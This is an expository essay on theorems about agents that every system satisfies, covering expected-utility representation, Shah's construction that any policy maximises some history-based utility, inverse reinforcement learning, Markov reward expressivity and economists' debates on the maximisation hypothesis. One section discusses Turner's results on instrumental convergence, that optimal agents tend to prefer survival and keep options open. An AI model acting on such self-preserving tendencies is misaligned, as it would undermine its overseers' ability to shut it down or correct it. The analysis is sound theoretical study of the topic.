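# Empty Theorems About Agents: Results That Every System Satisfies, and What Gives Them Content

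## What makes a true theorem about agents empty?

Several fields prove theorems about agents, meaning things that take in information and act on it. Economists model shoppers and firms, statisticians model someone who has to settle a question from data, AI researchers model programs, and cyberneticists, who study control and feedback in machines and animals, model thermostats and engine governors. Some well-known theorems from these fields hold for every system, including a rock or a machine that tosses coins. Such a theorem can be true, but learning that it applies to a particular agent tells you nothing about that agent. Results like this are usually called "vacuous", "trivial" or "empty".

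A theorem's emptiness is easy to miss because the proof is correct and the statement uses words such as "goal", "belief" and "model", which carry much of their ordinary meaning. A reader who finds no mistake in the proof then takes the conclusion to describe some special kind of thing.

### Agents, histories and utility

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), a paper on how to measure the intelligence of machines, gives a very general definition of an agent. The agent and its environment take turns, with the agent sending actions and the environment sending back observations and rewards. In the paper's example, a player guesses in each round whether two 50-cent coins will show zero, one or two heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent and the guesses are its actions. The complete record of guesses and tosses is the history, sometimes called the trajectory. A policy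 is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent can face, such as "always guess one head" or "count the heads, and change the guess if the coins look biased".

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry with free hands has utility 10, staying dry while carrying the umbrella has 5, and getting wet has 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the utilities were 8,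 4 and 2, taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

Outcomes can be as coarse as "wet" or as fine as a complete history. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, assigns utility to whole trajectories, so a delivery drone's utility can depend on everything that happens during the flight as well as where the pizza ends up.

A representation theorem proves that anything satisfying certain axioms behaves as if it maximised some quantity. Mohs's scale of mineral hardness is a simpler example of a similar idea. Topaz has 8 and talc has 1 because topaz scratches talc and talc does not scratch topaz. Any other numbers in the same order would do as well, so the 1 is not a quantity inside the talc. The scale still depends on a fact about minerals, because no numbers would fit if three of them scratched one another in a circle.

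The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem of this kind about agents in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with known odds. If the preferences satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. One of the axioms, transitivity, rules out preferring apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. The hardness scale similarly requires that minerals not scratch one another in a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, like several philosophers, warns that an agent that fits the expected-utility description also fits other descriptions, on which its beliefs break the laws of probability and it does not maximise expected utility. An agent can therefore fit the description without having a utility function inside it.

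### Content as exclusion

The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished a claim's truth from its content. In 1919 he was working with children in Vienna alongside the psychologist Alfred Adler, and it bothered him that Adler's theory and Freud's never failed. Popper (1957), in *Science*, compares a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it with a man who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could explain the drowning by repression and the rescue by sublimation. An Adlerian could explain both by feelings of inferiority, since one man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that either theory would fail to explain.

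Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend, so that during an eclipse the stars around the sun would seem to have moved slightly outwards. Photographs could have shown no such shift, and then the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded from this that a good scientific theory forbids certain things to happen, and that the more it forbids, the better it is.

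The content of a claim, in this sense, is what it rules out. "It will rain tomorrow" rules out a dry day. "It will rain tomorrow between two and three" also rules out days when it rains only at other times, so it has more content. "Tomorrow it will rain or it won't" is true but has no content, because it rules out nothing. Philosophers have tried to measure content more finely, but asking whether a claim rules out anything is often enough to expose a problem.

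Popper designed his falsifiability test for theories about the world. No observation can refute a proved theorem, so applying the test directly to theorems would make all of mathematics empty. When people call a theorem about agents empty, they are objecting to the claim that results from applying it to a particular system. Suppose every system in some class has a property P. If the class includes every system, then "this robot has P" rules out nothing the robot might do. If the class includes only systems that satisfy a demanding axiom, then "this robot belongs to the class" is a risky claim, and if it is true, the robot has P.

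Whether a theorem is empty also depends on the question we use it to answer. The angles of every flat triangle add up to 180 degrees, so their sum can't distinguish one flat triangle from another. But a surveyor who has measured two angles of a triangle can use the theorem to calculate the third.

### Three sources of emptiness

The most common source of emptiness is probably a free parameter, a quantity that the theorist may set after seeing the behaviour. Suppose a theory holds that every pigeon in a town square walks towards whatever it values most, and that the only evidence of what a pigeon values is where it walks. If one pigeon walks to the fountain and another wanders in circles, we infer that the first values the fountain and the second values walking in circles. The theory fits any path a pigeon takes, so nobody could use it to predict where the next one will go.

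In theories of agents, the free parameter is usually the utility function. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a paper on inferring language models' beliefs from their actions, points out that a sufficiently unrestricted utility function makes any pattern of action optimal, even for an agent with no beliefs about the matter at hand. The paper's definition of a near-rational agent is strict enough that an agent can fail to meet it. Utility may depend on the action and the true state of the world, but not directly on the agent's evidence, and the evidence must affect how much better one action is than another.

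A theorem can also be empty because it uses a definition so broad that everything qualifies. Suppose a business school defines a "strategic" firm as one whose present actions affect its later position, and then correctly proves that all firms are strategic. Even a corner shop that has never planned anything would qualify, because selling bread now leaves it with less to sell later.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) report in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that their own definition of an agent can be satisfied by every variable. They work with causal models, networks of variables that influence one another. They count a variable as an agent, relative to a given utility function, if it always responds to the rest of the network in a way that maximises expected utility. A constant utility function rates all outcomes alike, so every response is a best response and every variable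 in every model is an agent relative to that function. They remark that this description makes no false predictions, but only vacuous ones.

They therefore define a "non-trivial" agent as one whose way of responding to its inputs differs between at least two settings of the rest of the network. This excludes a variable that always responds to its inputs in the same way, but not one that changes how it responds to no purpose, because under a constant utility function every way of responding is equally good. To exclude purposeless change as well, a claim must specify a utility function that depends on outcomes.

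A wide definition is more misleading when the word it defines is attractive. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) lists the misuse of language among four bad habits in the field. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, summarising the paper, describes one form of this as the "suggestive definition", a new technical term whose everyday sense carries implications that nobody has justified. The summary also gives the example of "reading comprehension", which came to mean a system's performance on specific datasets. Calling a corner shop "strategic" under a wide definition likewise implies more than anyone has justified.

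Sometimes a theorem is precise but empty as support for the claim its title suggests. Suppose a mathematician proves that every finite list of numbers has a largest member and publishes the result as "Every Career Has a Peak". Columnists then cite it as proof that people decline after a certain age. The theorem does imply that a list of yearly earnings has a best year, but that year may be the last one, so the theorem is consistent with any pattern of decline or with none.

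The economist Paul Romer gives a programming example of the same problem. *Illustrating Mathiness* describes code that compiles without errors and prints the message "17 is the largest prime." A friend who knows the programming language reads the code and explains that it only sorts a list, so the message has nothing to do with what the code does. *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (Romer, 2015) uses "mathiness" for writing that mixes words and symbols but leaves room for slippage between the two, and between theoretical and empirical statements. Critics similarly object when people cite the good regulator theorem of cybernetics for a much stronger conclusion than its proof supports.

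### "For every" and "there is"

"Everyone has a mother" is true, and "there is someone who is everyone's mother" is false. The sentences differ in the order of "every" and "some", which logicians call quantifiers. The same switch separates an empty claim about agents from one with content:

- For every behaviour there is a utility function that fits it.
- There is a utility function that fits every behaviour of this agent.

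A theorist who chooses the utility function after seeing the behaviour can pick a new one each time, but a function fixed in advance has to fit everything the agent does.

Suppose a commuter who trusts the weather forecast leaves the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 0%, takes it at 60%, and leaves it again at 80%. Each choice is easy to explain by itself. The commuter wants free hands on the 0% day, to stay dry on the 60% day, and to get wet on the 80% day.

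No single set of three utilities fits all three days unless all three are equal. Let p be the chance of rain. Taking the umbrella has the same expected utility whatever p is, so its graph is a flat line. Leaving it has expected utility p × (utility of wet) + (1 − p) × (utility of dry with free hands), which is a straight line in p. At 0% this line must be at least as high as the flat one, since the commuter left the umbrella. At 60% it must be no higher. A sloping line that meets both conditions slopes downwards, so at 80% it is below the flat line and the commuter should have taken the umbrella. If the three utilities are equal, every choice is a tie, and this is the constant function that troubled Jørgensen and colleagues. So the claim that this commuter maximises the expected value of a single, non-constant utility function over those three outcomes could have been true, but it is false.

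Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the same utility function to work for every pair of lotteries. As Levine states it, if the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is one function u such that, for all lotteries L and M, the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under L as under M. The function is unique up to replacing u with au + b, where a is positive. Once a theorist has settled on u, they can't adjust it to fit the agent's next choice.

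The right order is not enough by itself, because the list of outcomes also has to stay fixed. If "wet on an 80% day" counts as a different outcome from "wet on a 60% day", each day has its own utilities and the commuter is easy to fit again. If each complete history counts as a separate outcome, a theorist can fit a single utility function to any policy.

### Empty statements as tools

An empty statement can still be useful. *Universal Intelligence* lets anything be an agent, including an algorithm that prints the digits of √e and a person pushing buttons on a keyboard, and acknowledges that its framework only describes roles. The breadth is deliberate, since it lets one notation cover games, exams, puzzles and, with the names changed, the controllers that engineers build.

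We can then use the notation to make claims that don't hold for every system. In the coin game with fair coins, three players who are all agents in the same undemanding sense win at different rates: one who always guesses one head wins half the rounds, one who guesses at random wins a third, and one who always guesses two heads wins a quarter.

The graph of a Bayesian network is a diagram of arrows between random variables. Levine calls it a "bookkeeping device" for conditional independence, meaning that it records which variables stop being informative about each other once others are known. A graph with enough arrows can fit any probability distribution over its variables, so the person drawing it commits to nothing about the distribution unless they leave an arrow out. Data can show that omission to be a mistake.

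Popper thought that much of what Freud and Adler said was important, even though it was untestable, and that it might one day find a place in a testable psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* attributes to him the more general view that an unfalsifiable theory can still be meaningful and enlightening, and may become falsifiable as people refine it or as technology improves.

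It is a mistake to draw a substantive conclusion from a statement that excludes nothing. A business school can define "strategic" so that every firm qualifies, and this does no harm as long as everyone remembers the definition. But a bank would be misled if it read that the corner shop is strategic and lent it money on the assumption that the owner has a plan for the supermarket opening across the road.

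## Does every possible behaviour maximise some utility function?

Every policy, even a rock's policy of doing nothing, maximises some utility function if utility can depend on the complete history. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this result well known among people who work on AI risk. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, used it to argue that an AI system can fit the expected-utility description without pursuing goals. Other researchers dispute this conclusion.

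### The construction

Suppose we know an agent's whole policy, so that for every history h we know which action it would take next. Shah defines utility step by step:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy receives a utility of 1 at every step, so over ten steps it collects 10, the most any agent can collect. An agent that departs from the policy even once collects at most 9. The policy therefore maximises total utility. This argument works for any policy, even in an unpredictable world, because the agent receives 1 for following the policy whatever it observes.

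Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A". Both maximise expected utility for some utility function, such as one that gives the robot 1 for each twitch. One reader of the post called these "Texas sharpshooter" utility functions, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

The idea appeared before the post, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which proposed training a model of what a user wants and then training an agent on rewards from that model. To argue that a suitable reward function exists, Leike and colleagues let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends, and rewarded the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belonged to H. If H isn't empty, an optimal agent stays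 within it with probability 1. The result's lack of content isn't a problem here, because they wanted to establish only that reward functions can specify any acceptable behaviour. They added that a real reward model might be unable to represent such a function, or might need an unreasonable amount of data to learn it.

One of that paper's authors noticed that Shah's version fails when an agent's actions affect how long it keeps running. Suppose a cleaning robot acts once an hour, and its policy is to switch itself off at nine o'clock but, if it is still running later, to sweep at ten, eleven and twelve. Switching off at nine earns 1, and then the history ends. Staying on at nine earns 0, but sweeping for the next three hours earns 3. The robot's policy therefore doesn't maximise the utility function.

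Keeping utility at 0 on every step after the first departure fixes this. The robot then gets no utility from disobeying at nine, so it does better by switching off. Shah replied that he had assumed infinite histories, for which either version works. The fix has a small drawback. A robot that has already disobeyed gets 0 for everything, so at ten its utility function no longer favours sweeping over any other action.

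Random behaviour needs more care. If an agent looks up its actions in a table that someone filled in by rolling dice, its policy is deterministic and the construction applies unchanged. The same is true of a program that uses a pseudorandom number generator, because the seed determines the generator's output.

An agent that tosses a real coin at every step is a different case. Let p be the probability that it chooses "left" and 1 − p the probability that it chooses "right". Its expected utility for that step is

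p × U(left) + (1 − p) × U(right),

which is a straight line in p. Unless the two utilities are equal, the line is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, so tossing the coin is a mistake. If they are equal, the coin-tosser is optimal, but so is an agent that goes left 90% of the time or always. The utility function can mark which actions the agent is willing to take, and it can't encode the odds.

A theorist who wants to explain the odds too can change the decision rule. In the "noisily rational" model, which is common in research on inferring goals, an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With two actions, equal values give 50–50 odds, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 90–10. With suitable values, this rule can also fit any odds in which no action has probability zero.

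### Two places and four policies

In reinforcement learning, programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. The reward at each step usually depends only on the environment's current state and the agent's current action, rather than on the whole history. Researchers call this a Markov reward. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, with later rewards typically counting for somewhat less.

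The choice of variables the reward depends on matters a lot, as a small example shows. There are two places, A and B, and at each step the agent picks where to be next. If its choice depends only on where it is now, it has four possible policies. The last column of the table gives the rewards r(A) and r(B), for being in A and in B, that make each policy optimal from both starting places.

| Policy | In A, go to | In B, go to | Rewards on places that fit |
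|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | r(A) at least r(B) |
| Always B | B | B | r(B) at least r(A) |
| Stay put | A | B | only r(A) = r(B) |
| Always switch | B | A | only r(A) = r(B) |

Each of the four policies maximises some utility function over histories. For example, an agent that always switches maximises the function that assigns 1 to the histories ABAB… and BABA… and 0 to all others. A reward on state-action pairs works too. There are four pairs (in A go to A, in A go to B, and so on), and the reward is 1 for the two that the policy uses and 0 for the other two.

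If reward depends only on place, fewer policies can be uniquely optimal. The agent can reach either place from either place, so its next move doesn't limit its later options, and it should go wherever the reward is higher. If r(A) is higher, only "always A" is optimal, and if r(B) is higher, only "always B" is. For "stay put" to be optimal, A must be at least as good as B when the agent is in A, and B at least as good as A when it is in B, so the rewards must be equal. All four policies are then optimal, and knowing the reward doesn't help us predict what the agent will do.

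So the claim "this agent maximises a non-constant reward on places" excludes two of the four policies. An agent that starts in A and never leaves could be following "always A", which fits the claim, or "stay put", which doesn't. We can tell which only by seeing it start in B.

When an agent has memory, a reward on state-action pairs can't always make its behaviour uniquely optimal. For example, an agent that repeatedly cycles through states A, A, B sometimes stays in A and sometimes leaves, so any reward that makes its behaviour optimal must make both moves equally good there. "Always A" and "always switch" are then optimal too. The reward can at most penalise staying in B, so it can't favour the cycle over these simpler policies, though a utility function over histories easily can.

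### What the construction leaves out

Like the theory about pigeons, Shah's function is useless for prediction. To fill in U for a history we haven't observed, we need to know what the agent would do after it, which is what we wanted to predict.

The function doesn't summarise the behaviour either. After 50 moves between two places there are 2^50 possible sequences, about a quadrillion, and in general both U and the policy need an entry for each. If a policy has a short description, so does its utility function. But the twitching robot's policy also has a short description, so having one doesn't make a policy the pursuit of a goal in any ordinary sense.

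The construction also does not support the idea that maximisers in general gather resources or protect themselves. Many writers on AI risk argue that agents with very different goals would share certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, because these help with almost any goal, which they call instrumental convergence. The AI researcher Alex Turner has studied when it follows from the mathematics, and his answer depends on what the utility function ranges over.

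In Turner's example, the agent sees a small black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes what it sees. Say the image has four pixels and the agent has three moves, and suppose first that utility depends only on what the agent observes. Dying leads to a single observation history. Flipping the second pixel instead leaves two free moves with four options each, so the agent can bring about any of 16 observation histories. If we assign these 17 histories utilities at random, the chance that the best one requires surviving is 16 in 17. Survival is better for most utility functions because it keeps more options open.

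Now suppose utility depends on actions as well as observations, as Shah's does. A dead agent can still press buttons in 16 different ways, and each way now counts as a different history, so both first moves lead to 16 histories. For any utility function that favours surviving, we can swap the utilities of the two sets of histories and get one that favours dying just as strongly. The two kinds of utility function are therefore equally common, and there is no general tendency towards either. Turner concluded that, in such deterministic environments, optimal policies for these utility functions tend to look like random twitching.

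Turner found an intermediate tendency toward survival when rewards depend on states. A four-pixel image has at most 16 final forms however long the agent lives, whereas the number of observation histories quadruples with every move. Survival therefore still has an advantage when only the final image matters, but in long episodes the advantage is much smaller than when the whole history matters. Even Turner's favourable cases concern keeping options open, and he notes that they don't directly show that an agent would seek money or social influence.

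### Inferring goals from behaviour

Engineers run into the same looseness when they try to work backwards from behaviour to goals. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act, say a skilled driver, and tries to recover the reward function behind the actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal when rewards attach to a finite set of states. Write the rewards as a list R, with one number per state. The policy is optimal exactly when

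(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

P_π is the table of probabilities for moving between states under the policy, P_a is the same table when the agent always takes action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the long-run value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires that, from every state, the next state under the policy is on average at least as valuable as the next state under any other action.

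For "always A", the condition reduces to r(A) ≥ r(B). For "stay put", it requires r(A) = r(B), as in the table. If every entry of R is zero, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for any policy, as it does for every constant utility function.

Ng and Russell called having so many solutions degeneracy, and they reduced it by looking for rewards under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible. This rules out the zero reward, under which every policy does equally well. But it helps only because they attach rewards to states. If rewards could attach to state-action pairs, giving 1 for the action a policy takes and 0 for any other would make any policy outperform its rivals by a wide margin.

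All of this assumes that the observed person acts optimally, but people don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p applied to R gives the observed policy. Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that ignores its input and always produces that policy.

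Suppose a man eats cake every evening. The obvious account may be that he wants to be healthy but has a weak will. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, and here is how they would apply to him:

- His reward is zero everywhere, and his planner produces cake-eating regardless.
- He is perfectly rational, and his reward is 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else. Shah's function is the same device, applied to histories.
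- He is perfectly anti-rational. He always picks the action with the lowest reward, and what he does has reward −1.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs can't be ruled out by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair contains enough information to work out the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. A program for a degenerate pair needs only the policy and a few short instructions, so its length is close to the minimum for any compatible pair.

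Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer because it has to specify how large each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planning would have to include the sizes of such effects. People also disagree with one another, and with their earlier selves, about what is rational. This argument is mostly qualitative, and they label the conclusion a conjecture. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account has the shortest program.

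Their firmer result is that if a planner p and reward R fit the behaviour, then so do the reversed planner and −R, with almost the same description length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a man who wants cake and plans well from one who hates cake and plans for the opposite of what he wants. This matters when building a machine to serve him. Without assumptions about planners, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function consistent with his behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

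More observation would not help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. They think the observer has to supply a "normative assumption", a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, one might assume that a choice the man regrets every morning is probably a mistake. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

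### Restrictions that give the claim content

A ban on constant utility excludes zero reward, the easiest case, but does little else. Shah's function isn't constant, and neither is a reward of 1 for everything except staying in B, which many policies maximise. The theorist must also limit what utility may depend on, and keep to that limit whatever the agent does, as with the commuter's outcomes in the umbrella example.

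Watching the agent in several situations adds more content. Suppose we conclude from an agent's moves that it gets more reward in A than in B. We then block the direct route from B to A and open a corridor, C, with the same reward as B. The agent loses no reward by going through C instead of staying in B, and C leads to A, so it should take the corridor. If it stays in B, we were wrong about the reward or about the agent's competence. The 1-or-0 reward on state-action pairs implies nothing about the new layout, because it has no entries for the moves into and out of C.

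Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact result of this sort for noisily rational agents. An observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or in one environment under two different discount factors. This holds even when the reward depends on the action as well as the state. The result assumes that we know how the agent turns rewards into actions, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann drop.

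If a restriction excludes some behaviours, it must also make some tasks impossible to express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways a designer might define a task for an agent: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each, they prove that there are environments with tasks that no Markov reward captures.

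Their simplest example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The four acceptable policies are always up, always down, always left and always right. To make all four optimal, a reward must make every direction a best move from every square, but then changing direction along the way is optimal too. Another example requires the agent to choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. In the world of A and B, this could mean accepting "stay put" and "always switch" while rejecting the other two policies. If staying and leaving are both best moves from both places, every policy is optimal. A utility function over histories can accept only those two. It gives 1 to histories in which the agent never moves or moves every time, and 0 to the rest. If the agent starts in a random place, only the two acceptable policies always score 1.

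These failures mostly concern sets and rankings of policies. If the designer wants one particular policy and the reward can depend on both state and action, the 1-or-0 function works unless a rival policy differs only in states the agent never reaches.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward whenever one exists and otherwise reports that none does. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this was more common when the policies in a set were less alike.

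One of their theorems shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is again the difference between "for every" and "there is". Only a single reward would let us carry what we learn in one environment over to the next.

These restrictions exclude some sensible goals. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express three kinds of task: tasks with several objectives, tasks where risk matters as well as the average result, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Exploring a cave while always being able to get back out is a modal task. Shah also notes that utility over snapshots of the world can't capture everything we care about. Whether someone is keeping a promise, for example, depends on what happened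 in the past.

The usual remedy is to put more into the state. If the state on the grid includes the direction of the agent's last move, a reward of 1 for repeating that move expresses "always move in the same direction". The state can also include a promise. But each addition lets the reward fit more behaviours than before. Once the state contains the whole history, we have Shah's construction again, and the twitching robot counts as a maximiser.

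## Is "people maximise utility" a tautology?

Economists argued about empty claims of maximisation long before AI researchers did. The problem goes back at least to 1829, when the historian Thomas Macaulay attacked an essay on government by the philosopher James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father. Mill had started from the premise that people act from self-interest and concluded that rulers will plunder their subjects unless somebody checks them. Macaulay replied that the premise is certain only if it means that people do what they choose to do. One man skips his dinner to add a shilling to a fortune, and another goes into debt to host balls. Both act from self-interest in this sense, so we can't use a king's self-interest to predict whether he will plunder anybody.

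Hudík's *Macaulay's Problem* names the dilemma after Macaulay. If self-interest includes every motive that could move a human being, Macaulay wrote, the claim that people act from self-interest is "identical", the word then used for a tautology. If it leaves out even one such motive, the claim stops being identical, but "at the same time it ceases to be true".

### False or empty

Hodgson's *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* (2012) makes a similar division in modern economics. Some economists have held that people maximise their payoffs, meaning stated rewards such as money. Experiments can test this, and Hodgson thinks they have refuted it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little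 as possible. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in a range of cultures and found that players rarely behaved this way.

An economist who says that people maximise utility can still explain the same results. A player who turns down an insulting offer presumably gets more utility from refusing than from the money. Hodgson's other example is a choice between a certain $10 and a 2% chance of $1,000. The gamble is worth $20 on average, yet some people take the $10. They aren't maximising expected money, but we can always say that they dislike risk and that the safe $10 gives them more expected utility.

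In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson remarked, in a passage Hodgson quotes, that any observable behaviour might conceivably result from utility maximisation. In *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), he asked economists for "operationally meaningful" theorems, meaning hypotheses that data could conceivably refute. One of his examples of a bad hypothesis, quoted in *Methodology for a New Microeconomics*, is that doubling all of a firm's inputs must double its output. If a farmer doubles the land, seed and labour and the harvest grows by only half, a defender can reply that some other input, perhaps the farmer's own attention, was scarce and wasn't doubled. No experiment could count against the hypothesis, so Samuelson called it meaningless.

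In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen made a related complaint, that economists explained people's behaviour by their preferences and then defined the preferences by the behaviour. He illustrated what this loses with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first protests, the second asks which one he would have taken. "The smaller one", says the first, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got.

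If preferring something just means choosing it, the second boy is right. Sen thought the first boy might have taken the small apple out of what he called commitment, a willingness to follow a principle even if it left him worse off. If every choice counts as a preference, we can't distinguish that boy from one who likes small apples.

### Boland and his critics

Lawrence Boland tried to put an end to such complaints in 1981, in a paper called "On the Futility of Criticizing the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis". He took the hypothesis to be that every decision-maker maximises something. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, lay out his argument in four steps:

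1. Observation can't verify a "for every" claim about an infinite class, and it can't refute a "there is" claim about one. However many white swans we see, "every swan is white" remains unproved, and "there is a black swan somewhere" may still be true.
2. "Every decision-maker maximises something" is about every member of an infinite class, so we can't verify it.
3. It also says that there is something each person maximises. A person could be maximising any of infinitely many things, and showing that it isn't wealth or fame leaves all the others. So we can't refute it either.
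4. A claim that we can neither verify nor refute is metaphysical, so empirical criticism of it is futile.

Boland denied that this makes the claim a tautology. "A triangle has three sides" is true by definition, whereas a person might, for all we know, maximise nothing. Hodgson agrees, though the philosopher Martin Hollis, who argued much as Boland did, used the word "tautology".

Whether Hollis or Boland is right depends on what "something" covers. If it covers any function of a person's complete history, Shah's construction proves the claim, even for sleepwalkers, and Hollis's word fits. Boland needs it to be possible for a person to maximise nothing, so he has to restrict what counts as "something". It may then also be possible to observe someone violating the restriction.

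In a 1983 reply, Bruce Caldwell accepted Boland's conclusion but gave a different reason. He blamed the failure to say what people maximise. If an economist claimed that everyone maximises "glitch", and nobody knew what glitch was, nobody could test the claim. Caldwell added that inconsistent choices wouldn't refute the hypothesis anyway, because the person's tastes or information might have changed between choices.

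Philippe Mongin argued in 1986 that the claim is refutable. As Hudík reports the argument, "there is something that she maximises" means that she can compare any two options and that her preferences never run in a circle. These conditions must hold for every pair and triple of options, so a single counterexample can refute the claim.

Dasgupta and colleagues attack the third step of Boland's argument with a deliberately silly hypothesis. They suppose that for every person who grew up outside a clinic, there is some air pollutant the person breathed in the first year of life that makes everyone who breathes it at that age completely bald by 25. This has the same logical form as Boland's claim, with "for every" and "there is" both ranging over infinite classes, but one person from outside a clinic who still has hair at thirty refutes it. None of the pollutants that person breathed as a baby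 can have the supposed effect, so we don't have to check them one at a time.

Inconsistent choices can be a counterexample to the claim that people maximise utility. Suppose a diner chooses soup when the menu has soup and salad, but salad when it has soup, salad and pie. If we set ties aside, no ranking of the three dishes fits both choices, because the first requires soup above salad and the second requires salad above soup. We can conclude this without knowing what the diner was trying to maximise. This also answers Caldwell's point about glitch, because the same choices show that she isn't maximising glitch, whatever glitch may be.

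The diner broke a rule that economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this rule, someone who chooses one option when a second is available must never choose the second when the first is available.

Boylan and O'Gorman (1987), in *The Falsifiability of the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis*, rejected both Boland's treatment of the hypothesis and Mongin's argument that it is falsifiable. Dasgupta and colleagues think Boland and Caldwell both argued badly, but agree with them that nobody can test the hypothesis by itself. They think the problem starts earlier, when the observer decides what the options are.

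### What counts as an option

Dasgupta and colleagues imagine a man who eats beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot ones. He seems to have no stable ranking of the two dishes. But if we count each dish in cold weather and the same dish in hot weather as different options, a single ranking of the four fits everything he does.

Their other example, which they trace to Sen, is a party guest who takes an apple when the fruit tray holds several apples, oranges and pears, but an orange when it holds one apple and several oranges. His choices violate the weak axiom if the options are "take an apple" and "take an orange", but not if "take the last apple and look rude" counts as a separate option.

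An observer who sees a violation can therefore conclude that she described the options correctly and the man is inconsistent, that she described them wrongly and he is consistent under the right description, or that she described them wrongly and he is inconsistent under the right one too. She can't try every description, because there are infinitely many, so such observations can't refute the hypothesis. They can't verify it either, because choices that look consistent may be inconsistent under a more accurate description.

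In game theory, a badly chosen description can make even an idealised player look inconsistent. In this game from Dasgupta and colleagues, Ann picks a row and Ben picks a column. Each cell gives Ann's payoff, then Ben's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Centre | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 10 | 0, 0 |

Bottom never gives Ann more than Centre and sometimes gives her less, so Ben assumes that she won't play it. Against the other two rows, Right is his safest choice. Expecting Right, Ann plays Top and gets 2. If Centre is removed, which she wasn't going to play, Ben can get something only if Ann plays Bottom and he plays Middle. He therefore plays Middle, and Ann's best reply is Bottom. She has chosen Top over Bottom when Centre was available and Bottom over Top when it wasn't, which the weak axiom forbids. Nobody would call her irrational,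 because she cares about the payoff and took the larger one each time. Game theorists therefore don't require consistent choices between strategies.

Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the difficulty also arises outside economics, because any test of a hypothesis also tests the tester's other assumptions. They conclude that an observer could refute the maximisation hypothesis on its own only if she controlled every conceivable feature of the situation and knew that she did.

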